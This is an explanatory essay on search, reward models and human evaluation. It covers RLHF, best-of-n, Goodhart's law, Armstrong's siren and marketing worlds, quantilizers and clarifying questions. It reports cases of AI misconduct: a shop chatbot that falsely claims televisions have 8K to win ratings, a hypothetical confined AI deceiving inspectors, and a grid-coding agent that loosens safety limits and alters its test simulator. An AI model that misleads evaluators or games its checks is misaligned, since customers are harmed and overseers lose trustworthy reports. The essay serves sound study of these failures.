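# Using human feedback to check what a search was really meant to find, and to guard against outputs that manipulate the evaluator

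## Background: searches, scores and the people who judge the results

A search generates or considers many candidates and keeps those that score best. An employer who ranks applicants by a test result runs a search, and so does a company that trains an AI model to produce highly rated answers. The score is a measurable stand-in for the true goal, which is whatever the people who set up the search wanted, whether or not they managed to state it. A search can therefore return something that scores very well but doesn't serve the true goal. As a safeguard, a person, called the evaluator, can also judge whether the output serves that goal. This check can catch problems the score misses, but it can also fail because evaluators have limited time and knowledge, and some outputs win approval through flattery or false claims.

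In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where a chatbot advises customers. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very fine picture), and the shop offers three models, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the full table of features, but the customer has only the chatbot's answers. Because the researchers invented the shop, they could express the true goal as a number. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a television without the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable television scores the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable model scores 1.

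Real shops don't have that number, so anyone who wants to improve the chatbot will be tempted to score its answers by the 1-to-5 rating that customers leave when the conversation ends. The candidates are then all the answers the chatbot could give, and the evaluator is the customer.

### Two kinds of search

The simplest search over answers is best-of-n. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can yield many different answers. The shop's chatbot drafts n answers, an automatic scorer gives each a number, and the customer sees only the highest-scoring one. The method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. It is also called rejection sampling or reranking (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

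The other kind changes the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. This has limits because good answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or safety rarely have one correct form. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so evaluators compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model.

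A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with a component that outputs a single number, the reward r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links rewards to choices:

probability that the evaluator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, A has an even chance of winning. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers fit the choices that the evaluators made. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so the comparisons don't fix an absolute level. A reward model can therefore pick the best of three bad answers without its numbers showing that all three are bad. The formula also treats all evaluators as sharing one set of preferences, but Liu and colleagues point out that in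 practice evaluators differ in expertise, attention and values.

In the last stage, the chatbot answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this movement, and it grows as the trained model's answers become less like the original's. Developers add the penalty because a model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

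Direct preference optimisation, a variant of this method, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Other variants replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, or with a program that tests whether code runs or a sum is correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that each of these methods has its own weakness. A score from an AI judge misses the flaws that the judge misses, and a program that tests only final answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

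Training resembles a search, even though nobody lines up the candidates side by side. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that they could describe the gains from optimising a reward model quite accurately by treating it as picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The description held for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the model's whole distribution of answers.

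### What was wanted, what a person approves, what the reward model predicts

Three quantities are easy to run together here. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate them in order to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people:

- R*, what the developers truly want, for example that an answer is correct. Establishing it usually takes several experts without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
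- R-human, what an individual evaluator with limited time approves. People in a hurry overlook subtle errors, and they tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
- R-train, the automatic score that the search optimises, typically a reward model's prediction of R-human.

If a customer insists on 8K and no television in stock has it, the three quantities can differ from one another in more than one way.

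| The chatbot's answer | Serves the customer? | Hurried customer approves? | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these has 8K" | Yes | Perhaps not | Possibly low |
| Three pages of repeated specifications | No | No | High, if longer answers tended to win in the training comparisons |
| A false statement that one of them has 8K | No | Yes | High |

The three pages exploit the gap between R-human and R-train. The reward model has learned an imperfect rule about what people like, and the answer satisfies that rule without pleasing anybody, as any reader will notice. Wen and colleagues cite a real case in which a summarising model was trained on ROUGE, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. The model earned high scores with barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues regard such failures as the less harmful kind, since people who recognise a bad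 output can reject it.

The false statement succeeds because of the gap between R* and R-human. The customer approves because they can't see the table of features, and even a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would give this answer a high score. Predicting human ratings more accurately therefore doesn't fix this problem, and may make it worse by steering the search more precisely towards whatever convinces people.

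Liang and colleagues observed this second failure in their shop. They trained a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, with another language model playing the customer, and it began describing televisions as 8K when they were not. They then tested a chatbot trained this way with real people, who rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average right after deciding what to buy. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65. True utility averaged −0.16, which is worse than if nobody had bought anything. For this chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility. The study was small, and participants were acting out assigned requirements. Still, their first ratings were sincere opinions that carried little information about whether the chatbot had served them well.

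An honest but unwelcome answer can lose to a pleasing one, so the search may discard it before any evaluator sees it (first row of the table). An evaluator who checks only the winning answer can reject it if it is bad, but can't recover a better answer that the search discarded.

### Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. The law applies even when the measure was a good one at the start.

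*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical example that also applies to the shop's chatbot. Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers. A is useful, with a true value of 0.9, B is mediocre at 0.6, and C is a flashy sales pitch worth 0.4. The chatbot gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. The score is 60% true value and 40% a surface quality such as enthusiasm, on which the answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. This gives A a score of 0.62, B 0.48 and C 0.64. The score would look good in an audit of the chatbot's ordinary answers, since its correlation with true value is about 0.88. But C, the worst answer, scores highest, so best-of-n will select it whenever it appears among the drafts.

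| Drafts per question (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value | Chance that C is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

A little searching helps because it weeds out B. More searching does harm, even though the score keeps rising. The outcome depends on the top end of the score's range, where ordinary answers give little guidance. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) generalises this to problems with right and wrong answers. It treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones, and whether extra drafts help depends on which group reaches higher scores.

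Random noise in the score has a milder effect. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the score equals the true value plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. The share of any apparent gain that is real then equals the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than average. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so searching harder never hurts. But in their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judgement, the true score rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and this simple kind of noise cannot explain the fall.

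Research on the economics of incentives supports a similar conclusion. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers paid for only some of their tasks shift effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems. Suppose an evaluation covers only some of the qualities people care about in an output, and the system has a limited budget of effort. If the evaluation has any influence on how the system divides its effort, the qualities it leaves out get less than they should. A chatbot scored on friendliness and speed will neglect whether the television fits the customer's requirement. The assumptions are weak, but the result shows only that some loss occurs, not how large it is. It applies to human ratings as well as automatic scores. Adding an evaluator's judgement to the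 score covers more of the qualities people care about, but not all of them.

### Where a human check can enter

People can judge a search at three points. The first is before it starts, when they can say what they want and what would count as failure. The shop might ask customers whether 8K is essential or nice to have, and what they would regret buying. The search's outputs can't have influenced these answers yet, but people leave out whatever they fail to anticipate.

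During the search, evaluators can look at candidates and correct the score as its faults appear. The comparisons in RLHF are an example. If evaluators start to see three-page answers, they can mark them down, and the developers can retrain the reward model on the new verdicts. The search then optimises partly for those verdicts, including the evaluators' mistakes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough, and that the finished system also needs testing against held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Held-out judgements are those used neither to train the system nor to rank its candidates. For the shop, they could come from a panel of people who read finished conversations with the table of features beside them.

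Holding the verdicts out prevents the search from fitting itself to them. It gives less protection against habits of judgement that the panel shares with the customers whose ratings trained the chatbot. If confident claims about 8K won over customers who could not verify them, they will probably win over a panel that cannot verify them either. Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, named the extreme cases "marketing worlds", options optimised to seem good, and "siren worlds", very bad options built to pass every inspection. Here the panel has an advantage because it can look up the resolution in the table of features.

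## How hard to search before a person looks

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if people chose the future of the world by inspecting candidate futures and approving the one that looked best. He was interested in options too large and complicated to check against any table of features. His extreme example raises the question of how many candidates to consider before a person looks at the winner, which anyone running a search has to answer early on.

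### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong starts with a malicious and very capable AI confined by its operators. It can only design possible futures, each with a plan for achieving it, and show them to people. If they approve a future, the plan goes into effect and works exactly as described. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show.

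Armstrong calls everything people use to judge a future their inspection criteria. These include the inspectors' values, the way they follow up a first impression, the statistics they ask for and any clever tests they devise. Even combined, these criteria are far simpler than a whole future, so they leave most of any design unexamined. The AI can create a siren world by making the examined part irresistible and hiding terrible suffering in the rest.

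The deception can be subtle. Armstrong imagines a design that looks complicated and a little frightening at first, but hints at something worth understanding. As the inspector digs deeper, the design confirms their own half-formed ideas about a good life, and every doubt they pursue leads to another confirmation. Patience doesn't protect this inspector, because the design becomes more convincing the longer they study it.

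The next step of the argument removes the AI, so nobody intends to deceive anyone. A siren world is one of the possible futures whether or not anybody designs it. A search through all possible futures will therefore come across it, and will return it if it does better on inspection than every other future.

Armstrong accepts that siren worlds may be rarer than futures that are simply pleasant, because hiding misery takes extra machinery, but he thinks marketing worlds would still outrank the good futures. A marketing world has no hidden evil, but everything in it serves the impression it makes, while a good future uses its resources to make people's lives good rather than to display their happiness to an observer. Armstrong compares two planners, one with a population of free and contented people, the other with puppets that will display any feeling on command. If an outsider ranks the two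 worlds on a scale that both planners know, the planner with the puppets will find it easier to score well.

Adding stages to the inspection doesn't solve this problem, because together they are just a longer set of criteria. Suppose a summary statistic narrows the field, an automatic check examines what is left, and a person looks briefly at the winner. A search that runs until something passes all three stages selects for options that score well on the statistic, pass the automatic check and make a good first impression on the person.

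Armstrong took the idea from indirect normativity, a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Under this proposal, designers would define an AI's goal as whatever a person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time under ideal conditions, instead of writing the goal down themselves. Armstrong worried about a version in which that person searches through possible futures. Christiano replied that his proposal used exhaustive search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, never to look for good worlds. He also didn't see why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. His reply doesn't refute Armstrong's argument, but it suggests that designers can respond by either limiting the search or strengthening the evaluation.

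### Are the top-scoring options worse than the others?

Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had skipped a step. Suppose A is an option's true worth and B is its score on inspection. The option with the highest B probably won't have the highest A, and the possibility of siren worlds shows that it could be bad. Neither point shows that it is worse on average than an option picked at random from all those that people would find acceptable. If B is the best available estimate of A, the option with the highest B is still the best choice. Even if B is unrelated to A among the acceptable options, choosing the highest B is no worse on average than choosing at random.

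Armstrong answered partly with an analogy. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples, because bananas take up all the land. He also argued that proportions matter less than whether the search set contains a deceptive option. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is deceptive (a siren or marketing world). A random search through 10^101 worlds will almost certainly include some acceptable worlds and no deceptive ones. A vastly larger search will include both, and a deceptive world will rank highest.

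Armstrong's critic objected that the odds for each world drawn are the same however many worlds are drawn. The objection holds if the searcher takes the first world that passes, but not if the searcher ranks them all and takes the highest. So Armstrong is right that the size of the search matters, provided that deceptive options outrank acceptable ones. That condition was the point in dispute, and the only support for it is the analogy with apples and bananas.

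*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of the analogy. If optimising the score converges, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum, because taking resources from those attributes can always raise the score a little more. If the minimum is low enough, people's welfare falls below any given level. The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for resources. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that good things often go together, so asking only for a low abortion rate might well reduce sexually transmitted disease too. This is plausible if the search is mild, but an extreme search could reach an abortion rate of zero by producing a world with no people.

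The dispute can also be put in statistical terms. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) treat the score as the true value plus an error, and work out how the winner's true value changes as the number of candidates in best-of-n grows. They assume that true values have upper and lower limits.

| Error in the score | True value of the winner as the search grows |
|---|---|
| Normal (bell-shaped), the same for all candidates | Rises towards the best possible |
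| Laplace, with larger errors more common than under a normal curve | Rises, then levels off above the average candidate |
| Heavy-tailed, so that huge errors turn up now and then | Rises, then falls back to the average candidate |
| Normal, but largest for bad candidates | Can end up below the average candidate |

The critic is right if errors are independent of quality. A very large search may then achieve nothing, but it doesn't end up worse than a random pick. Armstrong's fear comes true when the appearance of bad candidates varies more than that of good ones, because the candidates that look best are then mostly bad.

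We have some reason to expect this where persuasion is possible, because a false answer about a television, unlike an honest one, can include whatever sounds best. But that is a claim about particular searches, and Armstrong's general argument doesn't establish it.

Small differences in spread have large effects. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates the search size at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one, when the scores of each group follow a normal distribution:

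n* ≈ exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

μ is a group's average score, σ is its spread, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a spread of 1. Wrong answers catch up at about 3,000 candidates if their spread is 1.25, and at about seven if it is 1.5. The formula is approximate, particularly for as few as seven candidates.

The paper also proposes a way to estimate n* without knowing which answers are correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct. That assumption would fail if persuasive wrong answers made up the higher-scoring group.

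### Search size against the strength of the check

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, one in 1,000,000 is deceptive, and the rest are mediocre. Deceptive candidates rank highest, then good ones, then mediocre ones. If a fraction p of all candidates is of some kind, the chance that n random candidates include at least one of that kind is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a human check added, a person looks at the top candidate first. If they reject it, they move to the next one down, until one passes. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a deceptive candidate gets through.

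| Candidates searched | At least one good | At least one deceptive | One passes a check that catches 90% | One passes a check that catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

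If no person checks the result, the best size for this search is about 6,900 candidates, which returns a good one 99.2% of the time. A search through 10 million will contain about ten deceptive candidates, all ranked ahead of the good ones, so a person checking the results has to catch all of them before reaching a good one. Someone who catches 90% of deceptive candidates will probably miss at least one.

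A check that catches a share c of deceptive candidates makes the dangerous ones 1/(1 − c) times rarer, which offsets a search larger by the same factor. That factor is ten for a 90% check and 100 for a 99% check. Making the search ten times larger takes only more computing, but keeping the risk the same then requires removing nine-tenths of the evaluator's remaining errors.

Even this overstates the protection if the check makes the same errors as the first inspection. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of bad outputs catch 99% together, but if the same candidates fool both, the second adds nothing. Deceptive candidates reached the top by doing well on the first inspection, so a second person who judges in a similar way may catch only half of them, even if that person catches 90% of ordinary bad outputs. A check that catches half offsets at most a doubling of the search.

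What happens after a rejection also matters. If a rejection ends the search, the person in the example sees only one candidate. At 10 million or 100 million candidates, it will almost certainly be deceptive, and the person will approve it 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the search returns nothing. Stopping may still be better than moving on to the next candidate, which lets the search try every deceptive candidate it has on the evaluator. Using the rejections to train the system increases this risk further.

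Even random errors can quickly reduce a checker's value. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model gets 20.9% of school maths problems right with a single answer, and 77.2% when a perfect checker picks from 32 answers. The figure drops to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts are wrong, and to 28.7% when 30% are wrong. A checker that looks only at the answer's format achieves 21.3%, hardly better than not checking.

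The calculation's weak point is that nobody knows how common deceptive candidates are. If an expert carefully examines 5,000 candidates and finds no deceptive ones, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,700 are deceptive. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 600 times the rate in the example. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues prove a related result that a fault confined to the top-scoring share δ of candidates has little effect until the search considers about 1/δ candidates. A trial on a few thousand candidates therefore can't show that a search through millions is safe.

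### Searching less

Armstrong's main remedy is satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable option instead of seeking the best one. A reader suggested the simplest version, which Armstrong came to prefer to his own. It goes through the candidates in random order and takes the first acceptable one. In the example above, good candidates outnumber deceptive ones by 1,000 to one, so the chance of picking a deceptive one is about 0.1% however many candidates are available, which is lower than the risk in the best-of-6,900 search.

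The drawback is that a person has to read about 1,000 candidates and recognise the mediocre ones. If they wrongly approve 1% of these, they will approve about ten mediocre candidates for every good one, and the first candidate to pass will be good only 9% of the time. Ranking by score would have kept the mediocre candidates from reaching that person. Taking the first acceptable option therefore makes sense when the evaluator seldom makes ordinary mistakes and the main worry is a rare deception.

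One could also rank the candidates but search only a small set. Armstrong notes that 1,000 random futures would almost certainly include neither a deceptive one nor a good one, and guesses that finding a good one might take a trillion. A set can be large enough to include a good option and still be safe only if good options are much more common than deceptive ones.

Armstrong therefore suggests choosing the set of possible futures more cleverly. His example is 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as whether to turn on each of 25 different AI systems. These decisions lead to 2^25 possible futures, or about 33 million. He expects a set this small to contain no marketing worlds, and he expects it to contain an acceptable future because the decisions matter.

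The set is safer than a random one because it consists of futures that people might actually bring about, and people tend to act on their own preferences. Armstrong's critic had made much the same point, that favouring plausible futures indirectly brings in human values. The small number of options can't be what makes the set safe, because if one option in a million were deceptive, 33 million options would include more than 30 deceptive ones.

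Armstrong adds the condition that none of the 25 AI systems is trying to satisfy the inspectors. Another reader doubted that realistic options would be so benign. Nearly right AI systems are probably more common than exactly right ones, and the futures they produce might look like siren or marketing worlds.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes the source of the options an explicit part of the method. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it. The designers choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as the probability that a human would take each action. The system ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1, the system imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

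Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause, even if the score doesn't measure that harm. That limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor also shows that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. In the worked example, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth would return a deceptive candidate 0.1% of the time.

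Best-of-n has a similar property, since it makes any given answer at most n times as likely to be chosen as a single draw would. So taking the best of 20 answers from a model that people already trust is a rough kind of quantilizer.

A satisficing system might build a maximiser because that could be an effective way to get an acceptable result. A quantilizer is less likely to do so if the trusted distribution gives that step a very low probability. But the quantilizer's safety guarantee depends heavily on that distribution. If human behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million, picking from the top thousandth could raise the risk to one in 1,000. Repeated use can also multiply the risk. Over ten decisions, each picked from the top 10%, a harm that requires one particular combination of choices could become 10 billion times more likely. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly where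 ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

One of Armstrong's readers was appalled by this class of remedies, which seemed to amount to pursuing the wrong goal less effectively. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that if the score is fixed and depends only on outcomes, pursuing it less effectively is the only way to avoid disaster. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do this. The designers can correct the score once they notice such a trick, but there are too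 many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

They support this with a theorem about how much information a safe score must contain. The minimum is large if safe outcomes are rare and even a very capable agent would be unlikely to bring about any particular one. Suppose outcomes are scored on a scale where 1 is best and anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe. If optimising an arbitrary goal leads to a score of about 0.01, and an agent can achieve any given outcome with at most a one-in-a-million probability, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. Most phone photographs contain more than that, so the theorem isn't alarming with these numbers.

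Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need vastly more, since describing a single safe future might take terabytes. But the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats the values of different groups as unrelated. Human feedback on one outcome usually teaches more about other outcomes than either version allows.

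They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can provide, there is some score and some limited amount of optimisation that does better than not optimising at all. The proof doesn't identify the right amount, so people have to measure to find it.

### Measuring how far a score can be trusted

Gao and colleagues also worked out how the rise and fall of the true score depends on the amount of searching. They measured this amount by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fitted the gain in the true score:

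best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and then declines slowly. If the peak comes at 1,000 candidates, then by the formula a search through 60,000 still keeps about 91% of the maximum gain. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

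In one set of experiments, the usual penalty on divergence from the starting model worked like stopping the training early, and didn't give a better true score for the same amount of divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some models can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful than it. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors. By Gui and colleagues' reasoning, light tails are reassuring only if the errors aren't larger for bad answers.

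More human feedback can support a larger search. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues worked out how much larger, deriving an upper limit on the gain of roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Optimising beyond K = ln(pM) brings no further benefit and may do harm. Since K for best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons can support a search about ten times as large.

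The gain from training on more comparisons is small. One study trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model as the judge, and tried searches of up to 8,192 answers. The best true score rose in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Adding enough noise to reverse a third of the comparisons did not change the pattern.

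A limit on search size that suits one kind of check may be far too strict for another. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among up to 2,048 computer programs. When a learned model judged the programs, the true score of the chosen program peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. When the check ran each program instead, the true score kept rising and reached 0.831.

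Sometimes the true reward never rises, so there is no peak to stop at. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a score that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, but the true reward stayed near zero. Stopping early would have saved computing time without producing a better model.

The most recent evidence, from October 2026, suggests that such failures are uncommon among current reward models, at least in small searches for answers that a program can verify. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and its success rate had fallen by 5.9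 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered the success rate even when choosing between two answers, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32.

They also tested a way to set the limit. They used half of the questions to check whether the top-scoring answers were better than average, and reduced the number of candidates if they were not. On the other half, this raised the success rate in the six failing combinations by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 answers, but by less than one point on average over all 65 combinations. A reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers predicted the failures about as well as this check did.

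The shop could do the same by having experts judge a sample of the chatbot's highest-scoring answers alongside a random sample, and drafting fewer answers per question if the highest-scoring ones are no better. But Gui and colleagues could establish which answers were correct without asking anyone's opinion. If the experts fall for the same claims as the customers, they will think the highest-scoring answers are excellent, and the shop will see no reason to search less.

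## Asking people what they wanted, before and during the search

Searching less limits the damage a wrong score can do. A system can also try to improve the score by asking people what they meant. A customer who asks the shop's chatbot for "the best television you have" might mean the best picture, the best value for money or the easiest set to use. If the chatbot picks the wrong reading, even a perfect search will disappoint the customer.

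### What a question is worth

Suppose the chatbot gives the three readings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A recommendation scores 1 if it matches what the customer meant and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot immediately acts on the most likely reading, it will be right half the time, so its average score will be 0.

The chatbot could ask the customer instead, which subtracts 0.1 for the customer's time. Customers sometimes misunderstand a question, so we assume that their answers are right 90% of the time and that the errors split evenly between the other two readings. Following the answer is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting the 0.1 for asking.

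The general rule comes from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that follows this rule. A language model estimates how likely each possible wish is, simulates possible answers to several questions, and revises its estimates for each answer. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops when none has a positive net value. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

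Under this rule, a question has value only if some answer would change what the system does. Suppose the chatbot were 95% sure that the customer wanted the best picture, with the rest split evenly. If the customer then asked for good value, they would more likely have misspoken than meant it, so the chatbot should still recommend the best picture, and asking would be a waste of time. Skipping the question is sensible if the 95% is justified, but a system that is wrongly sure of its goal will also not ask.

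### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Designers who write a score for a machine may not realise that it can be interpreted in more than one way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine should treat the score as evidence about the true goal, and interpret it in light of the situations its designers had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a score that works well on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes across lava, which the score doesn't penalise. If it maximises the score as written, it drives straight in.

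Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that designers tend to choose scores that work well in their own tests:

probability of the stated score, given a true goal ∝ e^(βV)

V is how well the resulting behaviour on the test maps would serve that true goal, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. Alice's score would have produced the same behaviour on maps without lava whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it, so the robot stays uncertain about lava, even though it has learned a good deal about grass. In the experiments, it planned for the worst of the goals that remained plausible, and so drove around the lava. This approach worked less well when the robot first had to classify each patch of ground as one of the familiar types.

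The shop could interpret its 1-to-5 ratings in the same way. If it chose them after watching conversations in which the chatbot made no false claims, that choice is not evidence of how the shop values a high rating the chatbot gets by making one.

A robot this cautious also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can't be expected to work unless the robot considers the true goal or something close to it. It also doesn't involve asking people questions, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer "will be key".

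*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added the questions. This time Alice sets up a system to buy flights. She likes low fares but would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the score until the system picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a sample list. She doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the system buys a cheap overnight flight from the next list.

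Alice's score shows only that the $7 flight was the best on the first list. The new method gets more information by having her choose between two scores, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't have picked either flight from the full list, but by choosing the second score she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

The method selects the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the true goal. It scores each question by the uncertainty about Alice's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if her goal were known. Without the subtraction, it would favour questions so hard for Alice that her answers are close to random. In tests with simulated answers, choosing questions this way did substantially better than asking random ones, and also better than inverse reward design without questions.

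### Asking about things that haven't happened

People would rather be asked about some events before they happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns to predict the effects of its actions. It then generates imaginary sequences of behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It trains several reward models on the labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied with the results.

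Calculating the exact value of each possible question would take far too long, so ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence instead:

- one on which the reward models disagree most, since a label there is likely to change their predictions;
- one that they rate as highly as possible, to expose behaviour that scores well without deserving it;
- one that they rate as low as possible, to check that they have understood what is unsafe;
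- one that differs as much as possible from everything the person has already labelled.

In one test, the system had to reach a target while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it afterwards. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any of them, and the finished system never entered the trap. Two other methods could get human feedback only on places the system had visited. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and the systems they produced failed 75% of the time.

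Looking for sequences that the reward model rates highly is a small search for the model's mistakes, and a person sees the results before the system is in use. In the shop, it might turn up both the three pages of repeated specifications and the false claim about 8K, but a person without the table of features would probably notice only the repetition. The experiments didn't test whether people miss such mistakes, because all the labels came from programs with access to the right answer.

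Designers also have to choose how realistic the examples should be. The trap test depended on asking about positions the system could not have reached in training. In a car-racing game, however, ReQueST did best when its questions covered only sequences that were possible under its model. Strange examples can be informative but also hard for a person to interpret.

### Clarifying questions in current assistants

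Chatbots can ask people what they mean, but without special training or instructions they rarely do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each one was ambiguous. But when the task was to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that training on human ratings discourages models from expressing uncertainty, because people tend to rate direct answers as more helpful.

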